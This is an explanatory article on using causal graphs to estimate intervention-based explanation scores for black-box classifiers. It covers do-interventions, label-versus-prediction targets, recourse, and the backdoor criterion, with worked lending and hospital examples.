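# Using prior causal-graph knowledge to estimate intervention-based explanation scores for black-box classifiers

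## Causal graphs, interventions and the classifier to be explained

An intervention-based explanation score measures how strongly a classifier's decision depends on one feature of a case. It is how much the chance of a favorable decision would change if someone set that feature to another value, including through its effects on other variables. Analysts can rarely run this experiment, so they estimate the score from past records, which requires assumptions about which variables cause which. They usually represent these assumptions as a graph with arrows from causes to effects.

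A bank's program refuses an applicant a 48-month loan. Would it have approved the loan if the term had been 24 months? *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that answers such questions. In the paper's running example, LEWIS estimates a 28% probability that Maeve, a refused applicant, would have been approved if her loan had been for furniture. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered this kind of explanation in *Automated credit assessment*, a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, but that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

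Looking up how many earlier customers with 24-month loans were approved could mislead the applicant, because age may influence both the choice of term and the decision. Suppose the bank has 1,000 records, half from older applicants and half from younger ones. Of the older applicants, 400 chose 24 months and 100 chose 48, while 100 of the younger applicants chose 24 months and 400 chose 48. Suppose also that the program ignores the loan term and approves 80% of older and 30% of younger applicants. Then 350 of the 500 people who chose short loans were approved, or 70%, against 200 of the 500 who chose long loans, or 40%. This gap of 30 percentage points comes entirely from age, and a shorter term would not have helped anyone.

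### The vocabulary of graphs

A black-box classifier is a program that takes in the features of a case and returns a decision, and whose inner workings the analyst cannot see or chooses not to use. A typical example is a random forest of several hundred decision trees that a bank uses to approve or refuse applications. The classifier's prediction is written O, with o for the positive decision and o' for the negative one.

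The features themselves have causes, and a structural causal model describes them. It consists of measured variables, unmeasured background variables (often just called noise), and one equation for each measured variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and its noise. An example is

sales := 3 × capital + noise.

The sign := means that the right side causes the left, so the equation for sales can't be rearranged into one for capital. More capital increases sales, but a lucky year of sales doesn't change the capital the company started with. Together with a probability distribution over the noise, the equations determine how probable different values of the variables are.

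The equations define a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. "Acyclic" means no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. For instance, if capital has an arrow into sales, sales cannot also have one into capital. A modeler who thinks this year's sales pay for next year's capital needs separate variables for each year.

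*Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka, 2024) includes a causal graph for the credit ratings that Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan, gives its business customers. Industry type has arrows into capital stock, total liabilities and equity, number of employees, and annual sales. Capital stock also has an arrow into sales, and all five features have arrows into the rating.

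| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | a direct cause, one arrow away | capital is a parent of sales |
| Ancestor | a cause at any distance along the arrows | industry type is an ancestor of the rating |
| Descendant | an effect at any distance along the arrows | sales is a descendant of industry type |
| Chain | one variable acts on another through a third | capital → sales → rating |
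| Fork | one variable acts on two others | capital ← industry type → employees |
| Collider | two variables act on the same third one | employees → rating ← sales |
| Hidden common cause | an unmeasured variable acts on two measured ones | the owner's business sense, which no bank record holds, raises both capital and sales |

Chains and forks both produce correlation between the variables at their ends, so a correlation alone is poor evidence of what would happen if one of them were changed. In the 1,000 records, the loan term and the decision are the ends of a fork with age in the middle. A hidden common cause also forms a fork, but it is a worse problem because the analyst has no data on the middle variable.

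Holding age constant in the loan records removes a false association, but holding a collider constant creates one. Suppose income and collateral are unrelated among applicants, and a bank approves anyone who has plenty of either. Approval is then a collider, because income and collateral both affect it. Among approved applicants, those with low incomes will have unusually good collateral, because they would not have been approved without it. Income and collateral are therefore correlated in a sample of only approved applicants.

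### Setting a feature and observing it

An intervention, written do(X = x) or do(x) for short, sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system. In the graph, it erases every arrow into X and leaves the others in place. In the equations, it replaces the formula for X with the constant x.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate intervention with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are more common in hot weather. Shutting down all the ice cream shops removes the arrow from temperature to ice cream sales but leaves crime unchanged. Conditioning on low sales, by contrast, leaves the world as it is and restricts attention to the days when few people happened to buy ice cream, which are mostly cold days with little crime.

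P(o | x) is the share of positive decisions among the cases with X = x, and P(o | do(x)) is the share of decisions that would be positive if every case had X = x. For the loan records, do(term = 24 months) removes the arrow from age to term. All 1,000 applicants now have short loans, the program approves 400 of the older ones and 150 of the younger ones, and P(o | do(term = 24 months)) is 55%. Under do(term = 48 months), it is also 55%.

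The difference between two such probabilities is the simplest explanation score:

interventional contrast = P(o | do(x)) − P(o | do(x')).

It is the change in the chance of a positive decision when X is set to x instead of x'. In the loan example the contrast is 0, where the raw comparison gave 0.30. The two can even differ in sign. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through data on 700 patients, where gender influences both who takes a drug and who recovers. Of the patients who took the drug 78% recovered, against 83% of those who did not, which looks bad for the drug. But the estimated recovery rate if everyone took it is 83.2%, and if nobody did it is 78.2%, so the contrast is about +0.05. (Statisticians call this quantity the average causal effect.)

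Because the contrast is an average, it can be zero either when a feature never matters, as in the loan example, or when the feature gets some applicants approved and an equal number of others rejected.

The do-notation also assumes that an intervention replaces the structural equation of the variable in question and keeps all other equations unchanged, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*. If a bank started offering only 24-month loans, it might attract different applicants, and then more than the loan term would change. The intervention must also be well defined. Wang and colleagues mention obesity as a standard example of an ill-defined treatment. "Set the company's capital to 10 million yen" may have a similar problem, because a company can issue shares or retain profits, and sales may respond differently to each.

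The contrast describes the whole population, but the refused applicant asked about their own case, and the refusal is itself information about them. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers $10,000 for a correct guess at a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. Heads and tails have the same expected winnings, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. On this flip, however, guessing tails would have won the player $10,000. Questions about what would have happened in a particular case are counterfactual. They generally need stronger assumptions than interventional questions, because even a randomized experiment never shows both outcomes for the same person. The scores in LEWIS are counterfactual probabilities, though under suitable assumptions analysts can compute them from interventional probabilities and observed frequencies.

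### Total and direct effects

"If this feature were different" does not specify whether the other features may change in response. In an example with only the chain capital → sales → rating and the equation for sales from above, in millions of yen, the classifier uses only sales and gives a high rating from 30 million upward. A company with capital of 8 million and noise of +2 has sales of 26 million and a low rating. If its capital rises to 10 million and sales can respond, sales rise to 32 million and the rating becomes high. If its capital rises to 10 million but sales are held at 26 million, the rating stays low.

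The total effect is the effect through all causal paths, and here it flips the decision. The direct effect is what remains when the other features stay fixed, and here it is zero because capital affects the rating only through sales. In most cases, a feature acts both directly and through other features. If the classifier added half of the capital to sales before comparing the sum with its threshold, an extra million of capital would raise that sum by 3.5 million in total, of which 0.5 million would be the direct effect.

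The interventional contrast defined above measures a total effect, because do(x) lets everything downstream of X adjust. To measure a direct effect, the analyst must also fix the other features Z and compare P(o | do(x, z)) with P(o | do(x', z)). In a linear model, the direct effect is the same whatever values Z is fixed at. In a nonlinear model, those values can determine whether there is a direct effect at all. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, originally from 2001) illustrates this with a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is kept at its untreated level, which is none, but it has one if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect and the second the controlled direct effect.

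When an explanation targets the prediction, reporting the direct effect has a great practical advantage because finding it doesn't require a causal graph. The analyst changes one entry in the application, keeps the rest fixed, and runs the classifier again. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines explanations this way, by changing feature values and checking whether the classifier's output flips, without access to its internals. This test is also close to the one used in discrimination law. Pearl quotes an American court for which the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had been the same."

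But when a company raises capital, its other features change too. Galhotra and colleagues object to explanations by small changes to the input because the features depend on one another, so the changed application may describe a customer who could not exist, and advice drawn from it may not work. They also want to detect the influence of attributes that are not inputs. Their example is an online retailer whose prices depended on how close a customer lived to a competitor's store. Income was not an input, so its direct effect on the price would be zero by construction, but poorer customers tended to live farther away and so got worse prices. For advice, and for audits of indirect influence, the total effect seems the better choice, but unlike the direct effect, it requires knowledge of the arrows between features.

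### From a complete graph to fragments of one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the statistics of the 1920s, particularly the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. Galhotra and colleagues developed a way to apply it to somebody else's classifier. Their method, LEWIS, named after the philosopher David Lewis, requires a causal graph of the variables and a representative set of past cases with the classifier's decisions. It does not require the structural equations or the noise.

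But it does need the graph, and few banks have one. When a user supplies no graph, LEWIS assumes by default that P(o | do(x)) equals P(o | x). Applied to all 1,000 loan records, that default would attribute to the loan term the full 0.30 that is due to age. Galhotra and colleagues defend their reliance on a graph on the grounds that every explanation method makes causal assumptions, openly or not, and that an imperfect graph can still be useful. That defense seems right but incomplete. They also report that their scores are robust to slight violations of their assumptions, but they tested only a violation of monotonicity (the assumption that raising a feature never turns a positive decision into a negative one), so the result gives little assurance that the scores are robust to an arrow drawn the wrong way.

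In practice, people rarely know all the causal relations among their features, but they often know something about them. Takahashi and colleagues asked how useful such partial knowledge is, and proposed two assumptions about the arrows around the target. The sink assumption is that the target has no outgoing arrows, so it causes none of the other variables. The all-parents assumption is that every feature has an arrow directly into the target. A causal discovery algorithm then has to estimate the remaining arrows from data.

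With or without such an algorithm, the work proceeds in much the same order:

1. Choose the target. The prediction and the real-world label that the classifier learned to predict are different variables, with different causes.
2. Write down the known arrows, and also the ones that cannot exist. Age may influence the loan term, but the loan term does not influence age.
3. Find an adjustment set, meaning variables to average over so that observed frequencies yield P(o | do(x)). A graphical test, the backdoor criterion, shows whether a given set will do.
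4. Compute the score from the records.
5. Repeat the calculation under other graphs that fit both the data and the known arrows.

A score computed from one causal graph can mislead if the data fit another graph equally well. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. A mortgage applicant has too little in savings and too much debt. A graph in which savings reduce debt fits the data as well as one in which debt prevents saving. On the first graph, raising savings also lowers debt, so the total effect of savings on the application includes the effect of the lower debt. On the second graph, raising savings leaves debt unchanged. The plan that takes the least effort to get the mortgage under each graph ends in a refusal under the other, while a plan that takes slightly more effort and sets both savings and debt succeeds under both.

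Requiring a plan to succeed under every candidate graph leaves more applicants without one. When Li and colleagues relaxed this requirement in simulations with 20 variables, the number of applicants who received a plan rose from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number whose plan reversed the decision under the model that generated the data fell from 251 to 184.

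## Choosing the target: the real-world label or the classifier's prediction

Before drawing a causal graph, the analyst has to decide whether the target is the real-world label or the classifier's prediction. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on old patient records to recognize a disease. The label, Y, is whether a patient has the disease, and the prediction, O, is the classifier's output. Y and O have different causes and effects, and a feature can score 0 for one and 1 for the other. People often treat them as one variable, probably because a good classifier's predictions match the labels for most patients.

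The classifier computes its prediction O from the inputs, so O can't have caused any of them, and the sink assumption holds by construction. (A refusal may well change an applicant's finances next year, but next year's finances are different variables from the ones on the form.) Every input that the classifier uses is also a direct parent of O, so the all-parents assumption holds except for inputs that the classifier ignores, such as a column that no tree in a random forest splits on.

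Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, draw this graph explicitly. They start with a causal graph of the real-world variables, including the label, then add a node for the prediction, with an arrow from every predictor. A predictor that the label causes is therefore a parent of the prediction. They note that if nothing in the graph causes the label, changing the predictors can change the prediction but never the label.

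The argument from construction applies only to the classifier's actual inputs. A program that classifies X-ray images takes in pixels, but radiologists don't want explanations in pixels. For such cases, *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes a graph that contains the prediction and features that people can interpret. The method learns the graph's arrows from data and allows for hidden common causes, because we can no longer tell from the program's code which of these features affect the output.

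When the target is the real-world label, both assumptions are claims about the world. A customer repays a loan after applying for it, so repayment can't have caused the income on the form, and the sink assumption is safe. But a disease causes its symptoms, so the assumption is false when a classifier predicts disease from symptoms. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are like the disease example, with a system inferring causes (the labels) from their effects. Such tasks are probably less common in lending, where many labels are later outcomes. The all-parents assumption can also fail for the label, since a company's industry, for example, may affect repayment only through its sales.

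### A symptom and its disease

Suppose that half of all patients have the disease, so P(Y=1) = 0.5, and that the disease causes a symptom X, with P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2. Among 1,000 patients there are then:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 100 | 400 |

Of the 550 patients with the symptom, 450 (82%) are ill. Of the 450 without it, 50 (11%) are ill, so the observed contrast is about 0.71.

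The graph has one arrow, from Y to X. A drug that suppresses the symptom cuts this arrow and leaves the disease alone, so half the patients are ill whether or not they take it:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Now suppose the hospital uses the best classifier whose only input is the symptom. It outputs "ill" if X = 1 and "healthy" otherwise, and it is correct for 850 of the 1,000 patients. Since O equals X, the interventional contrast for the prediction is 1 − 0 = 1. If every patient took the drug, the classifier would output "healthy" for all 1,000 and be wrong for 500 of them.

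Without a graph, the default is to replace P(o | do(x)) with P(o | x). In this example, that happens to give the right answer for the prediction, but it is off by the full 0.71 for the label.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give a version of this case in which a hospital uses a classifier to predict, from symptoms and other data, whether visitors without a recent Covid test are infected. A visitor who takes cough drops may be classified as uninfected, but is just as infectious as before.

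*CAS* (2026) writes the two kinds of target side by side:

f(x) − f_base and E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x].

The left expression is the distance between the model's output for a case x and a reference output, such as the average. The right expression is the average difference in the real outcome between setting the features to a₁ and setting them to a₀, among cases like x. A symptom can account for most of the left expression but none of the right one.

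Effects on the label are harder to estimate than effects on the prediction, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it again on changed inputs, but nobody can rerun the real-world process that produced the label. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate these effects with a neural network trained on simulated tables, for which they knew the true effect of setting each feature. Given a new table, the network estimates how much the label would change if someone set each feature to a high value instead of a low one. In a small test model where the label caused a feature, SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the features, gave that feature high importance, while FADO estimated its effect on the label as about zero.

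On new simulated tables from linear models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. The correlation fell to 0.74 when the models included hidden common causes. Flaxman and colleagues also point out that in linear models with normally distributed noise, it is generally impossible to tell from the data which way an arrow points. In that case the network averages over the possible graphs, weighting each by how common it was in training. FADO's answers for the label therefore depend partly on the simulations its designers chose.

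### Treating the inputs as causes of the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that explaining the prediction requires almost no causal knowledge. They draw a graph with two layers. The upper layer holds the true features of the applicant or patient, which may influence one another in any way. The lower layer holds the numbers entered into the program. Each number normally equals the true feature above it, and every number has an arrow into the output.

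An intervention on an input, in this graph, changes what someone enters and not the person it describes. It cuts the arrow from the true feature to the input, and the other inputs keep the joint distribution they had. For a single feature this gives

E[O | do(X₁ = x₁)] = E[f(x₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)].

To compute the right side, the analyst overwrites X₁ in every record, runs the program and averages the outputs. This requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues stress that they mean the system's output, not a fact about the outside world, and they allow that the attribute the program predicts may be a cause of the features. Their approach therefore handles the symptom example, where the effect of the input on the output is 1 regardless of the disease.

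The main alternatives to intervention-based scores condition on a feature instead of setting it. In a simple example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input, and X₁ and X₂ are always equal, with both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Shapley values divide the output f(1, 1) = 1 between the features by averaging what each feature adds over all possible orders of revealing them.

Before either value is known, the expected output is 1/2. With conditioning, learning first that X₂ = 1 raises it to 1, because X₁ must then also be 1, and learning X₁ afterwards adds nothing. If X₁ comes first, X₂ adds nothing. X₂ therefore gets the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, the same as X₁, even though only X₁ determines the output. With interventions on the inputs, setting X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and X₂ gets 0.

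This seems to show decisively that conditioning fails. The accompanying experiments are less decisive. Janzing and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors for the interventional one. But they defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is already the effect with the other inputs held fixed, so someone who wants the total effect would reject that definition.

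Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees with Janzing and colleagues and argues that conditioning amounts to drawing an arrow between two correlated features, first in one direction and then in the other, and averaging the results. Overwriting inputs one at a time can produce the impossible cases that Galhotra and colleagues object to, such as a driver's license holder under 16, but Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that analysts can often at least partly fix.

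Work of this kind continues. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, treat the inputs as causes without parents and deliberately leave out the mechanisms of the real world. Their method searches for a region A of possible inputs and a region B of possible outputs such that inputs in A lead to outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. They estimate the strength of this relation as

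(share of inputs inside A with output in B) × (share of inputs outside A with output outside B).

In the hospital example, with A as "has the symptom" and B as "ill," the score is 1 × 1 = 1. This score is correct for the classifier but would be badly wrong as a statement about the disease.

Irrelevant features can still get credit when the target is the classifier's prediction. Chen and colleagues draw whole records from inside and outside the region. In the example with two equal features, every record with X₂ = 1 also has X₁ = 1, so the region "X₂ = 1" gets a perfect score for a function that never uses X₂. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by setting one input and letting the others keep their overall distribution.

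### Letting the features respond

Galhotra and colleagues start from a change in the world. For a classifier f with inputs I, they compute

P(o | do(x)) = Σᵢ 1[f(i) = o] · P(I = i | do(x)),

where 1[f(i) = o] is 1 if the classifier approves the application i and 0 if it doesn't. In words, they first work out how people's applications would look after the change, and then run the classifier on those applications. The feature X needn't be an input at all, which is how Galhotra and colleagues can give income a score in the case of the online retailer. They also prove that a feature with no causal path to the prediction gets a score of zero on all three of their measures.

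In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) reject Janzing and colleagues' separation of real features from inputs. They argue that overwriting inputs can capture only direct effects, and so ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker, that act through other features. They illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Overwriting inputs gives the same explanation for a fall day and a winter day that are both 13 degrees Celsius. Heskes and colleagues find this unsatisfying because 13 degrees is cold for fall and warm for winter, and the season partly determines the temperature.

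Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object similarly in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that if one feature causes another, setting the first and drawing the second from its usual distribution contradicts the causal graph. They treat the choice of target as a separate question. Two existing methods intervene on the real features in the same way, but one then averages the real outcome Y and the other averages the model's output f(x).

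This leaves three quantities to distinguish, and we can compute each by extending the hospital example slightly. Suppose half the patients, chosen at random, got a vaccine, and that 20% of the vaccinated and 80% of the unvaccinated have the disease, so the overall rate is still 50%. The vaccine affects the symptom only through the disease, and the classifier still uses only the symptom. The chance of the symptom is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 without vaccination and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 with it.

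| Change | Effect on the prediction, other inputs fixed | Effect on the prediction, features respond | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom present instead of absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No vaccine instead of vaccine | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Janzing and colleagues would report the first column of effects, and Galhotra and colleagues the second. Each group could fairly call the other's number misleading. If an engineer is told that vaccination matters to the program, they will look for it in the code and not find it. A patient told that it doesn't matter might skip a vaccine that cuts the chance of an "ill" prediction by more than half.

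The example with two equal features doesn't count against the second column, since Galhotra and colleagues intervene on features, whereas the criticized methods condition on them. The contrast for X₂ depends on why the two features are always equal. If X₂ causes X₁, changing X₂ in the world changes the output, and the contrast is 1. If X₁ causes X₂, or something else causes both, the contrast is 0. Choosing between these values requires knowing which causal explanation is true.

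The causal graph may have to include the label, even when the prediction is the target. If the label is a disease that causes both cough and fever, leaving it out of the graph hides a common cause of two inputs. An analyst estimating how treating the cough would change the prediction could then mistake part of the fever's influence for the cough's.

### Auditing a function and advising a person

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither side of the earlier dispute about conditioning is right in general, and that the way to handle missing features should depend on the application. The choice of target similarly depends on the application. A bank that wants to know whether its classifier misuses a field on the form should overwrite that field and leave the others unchanged. An applicant who is about to change something in their life needs to know what else will change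 with it.

König and colleagues make this distinction between contesting a decision and seeking recourse, which means taking actions that would reverse it. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that shows what the model actually based it on, even if that basis is bad, while someone seeking recourse needs advice that accounts for real-world causal links.

But letting the features respond is not enough to produce good advice. In the table, the symptom has an effect of 1 on the prediction under both approaches, so a method that looks for the easiest way to flip the prediction would recommend cough drops. Galhotra and colleagues' recourse method targets the prediction, which does not by itself rule out such advice. König and colleagues argue that a hospital that guaranteed admission to everyone who followed the advice would commit itself to misclassifying them. Without a guarantee,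 the advice may stop working as soon as the hospital retrains its classifier on people who followed it. They therefore recommend only actions on causes of the label, which in the example means vaccination.

Lenders face the same problem when customers open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores, an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, an action has separate effects on the features and the true label. People take the actions the lender recommends, the lender retrains on the result, and the cycle repeats. Avasarala and colleagues found, on real and partly simulated credit data, that models that accounted for the causal effects of these actions gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect the label.

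One could instead train the classifier to rely less on symptoms, but that lowers accuracy. In the hospital example, predicting from vaccination alone is correct 80% of the time, compared with 85% when predicting from the symptom. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes leaving the classifier unchanged and recommending only actions that also improve the real-world label.

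Targeting the real-world label makes sense when the label is worth improving. König and colleagues concede that gaming a classifier may be justified if its task is morally questionable. A person in that position has good reason to ask only about the prediction.

### One symbol for two targets

Takahashi and colleagues follow LEWIS in defining their scores for the prediction O, but they switch to Y when they write out the counterfactuals. From then on, Y stands for both the variable in the graph that generates the data and the variable whose change they score. In their simulations, the graph generates a label, a classifier learns to predict it, and they report scores for the classifier's predictions.

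The double use affects Takahashi and colleagues' claim about reverse causation. They argue that if the target has an arrow into a feature, changing the feature won't change the target, so Nesuf is 0. (Nesuf is the probability that the decision would be positive under one value of the feature and negative under the other.) This is correct for the label, since changing the symptom, for example, doesn't change whether the patient is ill. But it is false for the prediction, because the classifier predicts "ill" exactly when the symptom is present, which makes Nesuf 1. The simulations that precede the claim could not have exposed the error, because none of their five graphs has an arrow from the target to a feature.

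Shimizu, one of the three authors, had kept the label and the prediction separate in the 2017 paper with Blöbaum. The two assumptions that Takahashi and colleagues propose need almost no evidence if they are about the prediction, but then the argument about reverse causation no longer supports them. If they are about the label, they do need evidence, and a hospital could easily find both false.

The confusion probably does little harm in the Shiga Bank application, because the label there is itself a decision. The bank presumably assigned each credit rating after looking at the company's figures, so the rating did not cause those figures.

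## When and how to adjust: the backdoor criterion

With the target settled, the analyst still has to get P(o | do(x)) out of records in which nobody intervened. The usual way is adjustment. The analyst sorts the cases into groups that share the same values c of some variables C (the adjustment set), takes the share of positive decisions among the cases with X = x in each group, and averages these shares over the whole population:

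P(o | do(x)) = Σ_c P(o | x, c) · P(c).

For the 1,000 loan records, adjusting for age (C) means averaging approval rates of 80% and 30%, which gives the correct 55% for either loan term.

Other choices of C can give wrong answers. The backdoor criterion, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1993, tests a choice using only the graph. C passes if

1. no member of C is a descendant of X, and
2. C blocks every path between X and the target that enters X through an arrowhead.

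A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, regardless of the arrows' direction, and a backdoor path is one that starts with an arrow pointing into X. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) gives the rules for blocking. C blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C.

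To see why both conditions are there, start from an identity that holds for any C:

P(o | do(x)) = Σ_c P(o | do(x), c) · P(c | do(x)).

If C contains no descendants of X, setting X doesn't change C, so P(c) can replace P(c | do(x)). If C also blocks every backdoor path from X to O, then among cases with the same value of C, those that happen to have X = x have the same distribution of O as the whole group would if X were set to x. P(o | x, c) can therefore replace P(o | do(x), c), and the two replacements together give the adjustment formula.

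The raw share P(o | x) averages the same group rates but weights them by P(c | x) instead of P(c). Of the applicants with 24-month loans, 80% are older, so the raw share is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

### One table and three graphs

Suppose a bank's classifier has rated 1,000 companies. Its inputs are capital X (1 if large, 0 if small), sales Z (1 if high, 0 if low), and some other features unrelated to either.

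| Group | Companies | Rated high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sales, large capital | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| High sales, small capital | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Low sales, large capital | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Low sales, small capital | 400 | 40 | 10% |

In symbols, P(Z=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Z=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Z=0) = 0.2. Capital and sales are associated, and at least three explanations are compatible with the table.

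If companies with high sales invest their profits in capital, then Z → X, and capital has a backdoor path, capital ← sales → rating, so the analyst must adjust for sales. The share of high ratings would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50% if every company had large capital, and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% if every company had small capital, a contrast of 0.20. Nothing in the graph causes sales, so the raw comparison is correct for sales. Of the 500 companies with high sales, 330 have a high rating, compared with 70 of the other 500, a contrast of 0.66 − 0.14 = 0.52.

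If capital instead pays for growth in sales (X → Z), capital needs no adjustment, and its contrast is 310/500 − 90/500 = 0.44. Sales now has the backdoor path. Adjusting for capital gives 0.60 for high sales and 0.20 for low sales, a contrast of 0.40.

Or perhaps capital and sales don't influence each other, and the owner's unrecorded business sense raises both. Each feature then has a backdoor path through this hidden cause, such as capital ← business sense → sales → rating. Sales is in the middle of that path, so holding sales fixed blocks it without measuring business sense. Janzing and colleagues make the same point with a graph in which a hidden variable influences three inputs. In the business example, the contrasts are 0.20 for capital and 0.40 for sales.

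| Graph | Contrast for capital | Contrast for sales | Sales minus capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales → capital | 0.20 | 0.52 | +0.32 |
| Capital → sales | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

So with the same records, sales can be by far the more important feature or slightly the less important one, depending on an arrow that we can't infer from the table. More data of this kind would not help, because all three graphs fit the table exactly.

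### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for every recorded variable can remove part of the effect being estimated. If capital raises sales, for example, then sales is a mediator, a variable through which part of the effect passes. Adjusting for sales gives 0.20 for capital instead of 0.44, because comparing companies with equal sales leaves out the effect capital has through sales.

Over-adjustment can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, looked at house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Houses farther from the main employment centers cost more. Zhao and Hastie take this raw trend as the total effect of distance, because the other recorded variables are unlikely to determine where an area lies. But when they trained a random forest on all the variables and changed only the distance, the predicted price fell as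 distance increased, most clearly in areas very close to the city. They interpret this to mean that people would pay more to live near the center if crime and other factors were equal, but those factors also differ with distance. They say the arrows in these examples rest only on their subjective judgment.

Colliders are harder to spot. Suppose half of all companies are expanding and, independently, half are behind on their taxes. The expanding companies have large capital and the rest have small capital. The classifier gives companies a low rating if they are behind on their taxes and a high rating otherwise, so capital has no effect on the rating. A loan officer visits 80% of the companies that are expanding, behind on their taxes, or both, and no others. The analyst has data only on capital, visits and ratings.

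Without adjustment the analyst gets the right answer, since 50% of companies have a high rating whether their capital is large or small. But suppose the analyst adjusts for the visit:

- With large capital, 50% have a high rating in both the visited and the unvisited group, so the average is 50%.
- With small capital, every visited company is behind on its taxes, so none has a high rating. Of the unvisited ones, 83% do. Overall, 60% of companies had a visit, so the average is 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 83% = 33%.

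That gives a contrast of 0.17 for capital, which has no effect on the rating. The path capital ← expansion → visit ← taxes → rating was blocked until the analyst held the visit, a collider, fixed. The visit isn't an effect of capital and could easily have come before it, so the common advice to adjust for anything recorded beforehand would include the visit.

Some variables are both confounders and colliders. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph with two backdoor paths, X₁ ← X₄ → Y and X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y. The analyst must adjust for X₄ to block the first path, but doing so opens the second, so the analyst must also adjust for X₃ or X₅. Econometricians call variables that make an estimate worse when added to a regression "bad controls." Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) argue in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that the traditional literature covers them poorly, and they work through a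 series of examples with graphs.

### Finding a set that works

If X has no open backdoor path to the target, the empty set satisfies the backdoor criterion, and we can compare the target across values of X without adjustment. This happens when no cause of X affects the target other than through X, as when X is assigned at random, or when every backdoor path contains a collider.

Otherwise, the parents of X are usually the easiest variables to adjust for. They always satisfy the backdoor criterion if the graph has no hidden common causes and the target isn't a parent of X. A parent of X can't be a descendant of X, because the graph has no cycles. Every backdoor path begins with an arrow from some parent into X. Since that arrow points away from the parent, the parent can't be a collider on the path, so holding it fixed blocks the path.

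A person who knows what determines X can therefore compute its contrast without knowing the rest of the graph. For example, someone who knows the bank's rules for setting loan terms could score the loan term without knowing how income affects savings.

Both provisos matter. In the graph with hidden business sense, capital has no measured parents, so an analyst who adjusts only for measured parents adjusts for nothing and gets 0.44 instead of 0.20. If the target is a parent of X, as a disease is of its symptom, there is no variable between them to hold fixed, but the contrast is 0 anyway, as in the hospital example.

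The analyst can also adjust for variables other than the parents. On a path X₁ ← X₃ ← X₄ → Y, holding either X₃ or X₄ fixed blocks the path, so the analyst can choose whichever the bank recorded more reliably.

Adjusting for a set that fails the backdoor criterion can also give the right answer. Shpitser and colleagues give the example of a drug, its outcome and long-term alcohol abuse, where nobody knows whether the drinking or the drug came first. If the drinking came first, it affects both the choice of drug and the outcome, so the analyst must adjust for it. If it came later, it is a descendant of the drug and fails the criterion, but it had no time to affect the outcome. Adjusting for it then changes nothing, since P(o | x, c) is the same for every c. The analyst can therefore adjust for alcohol abuse without knowing which came first.

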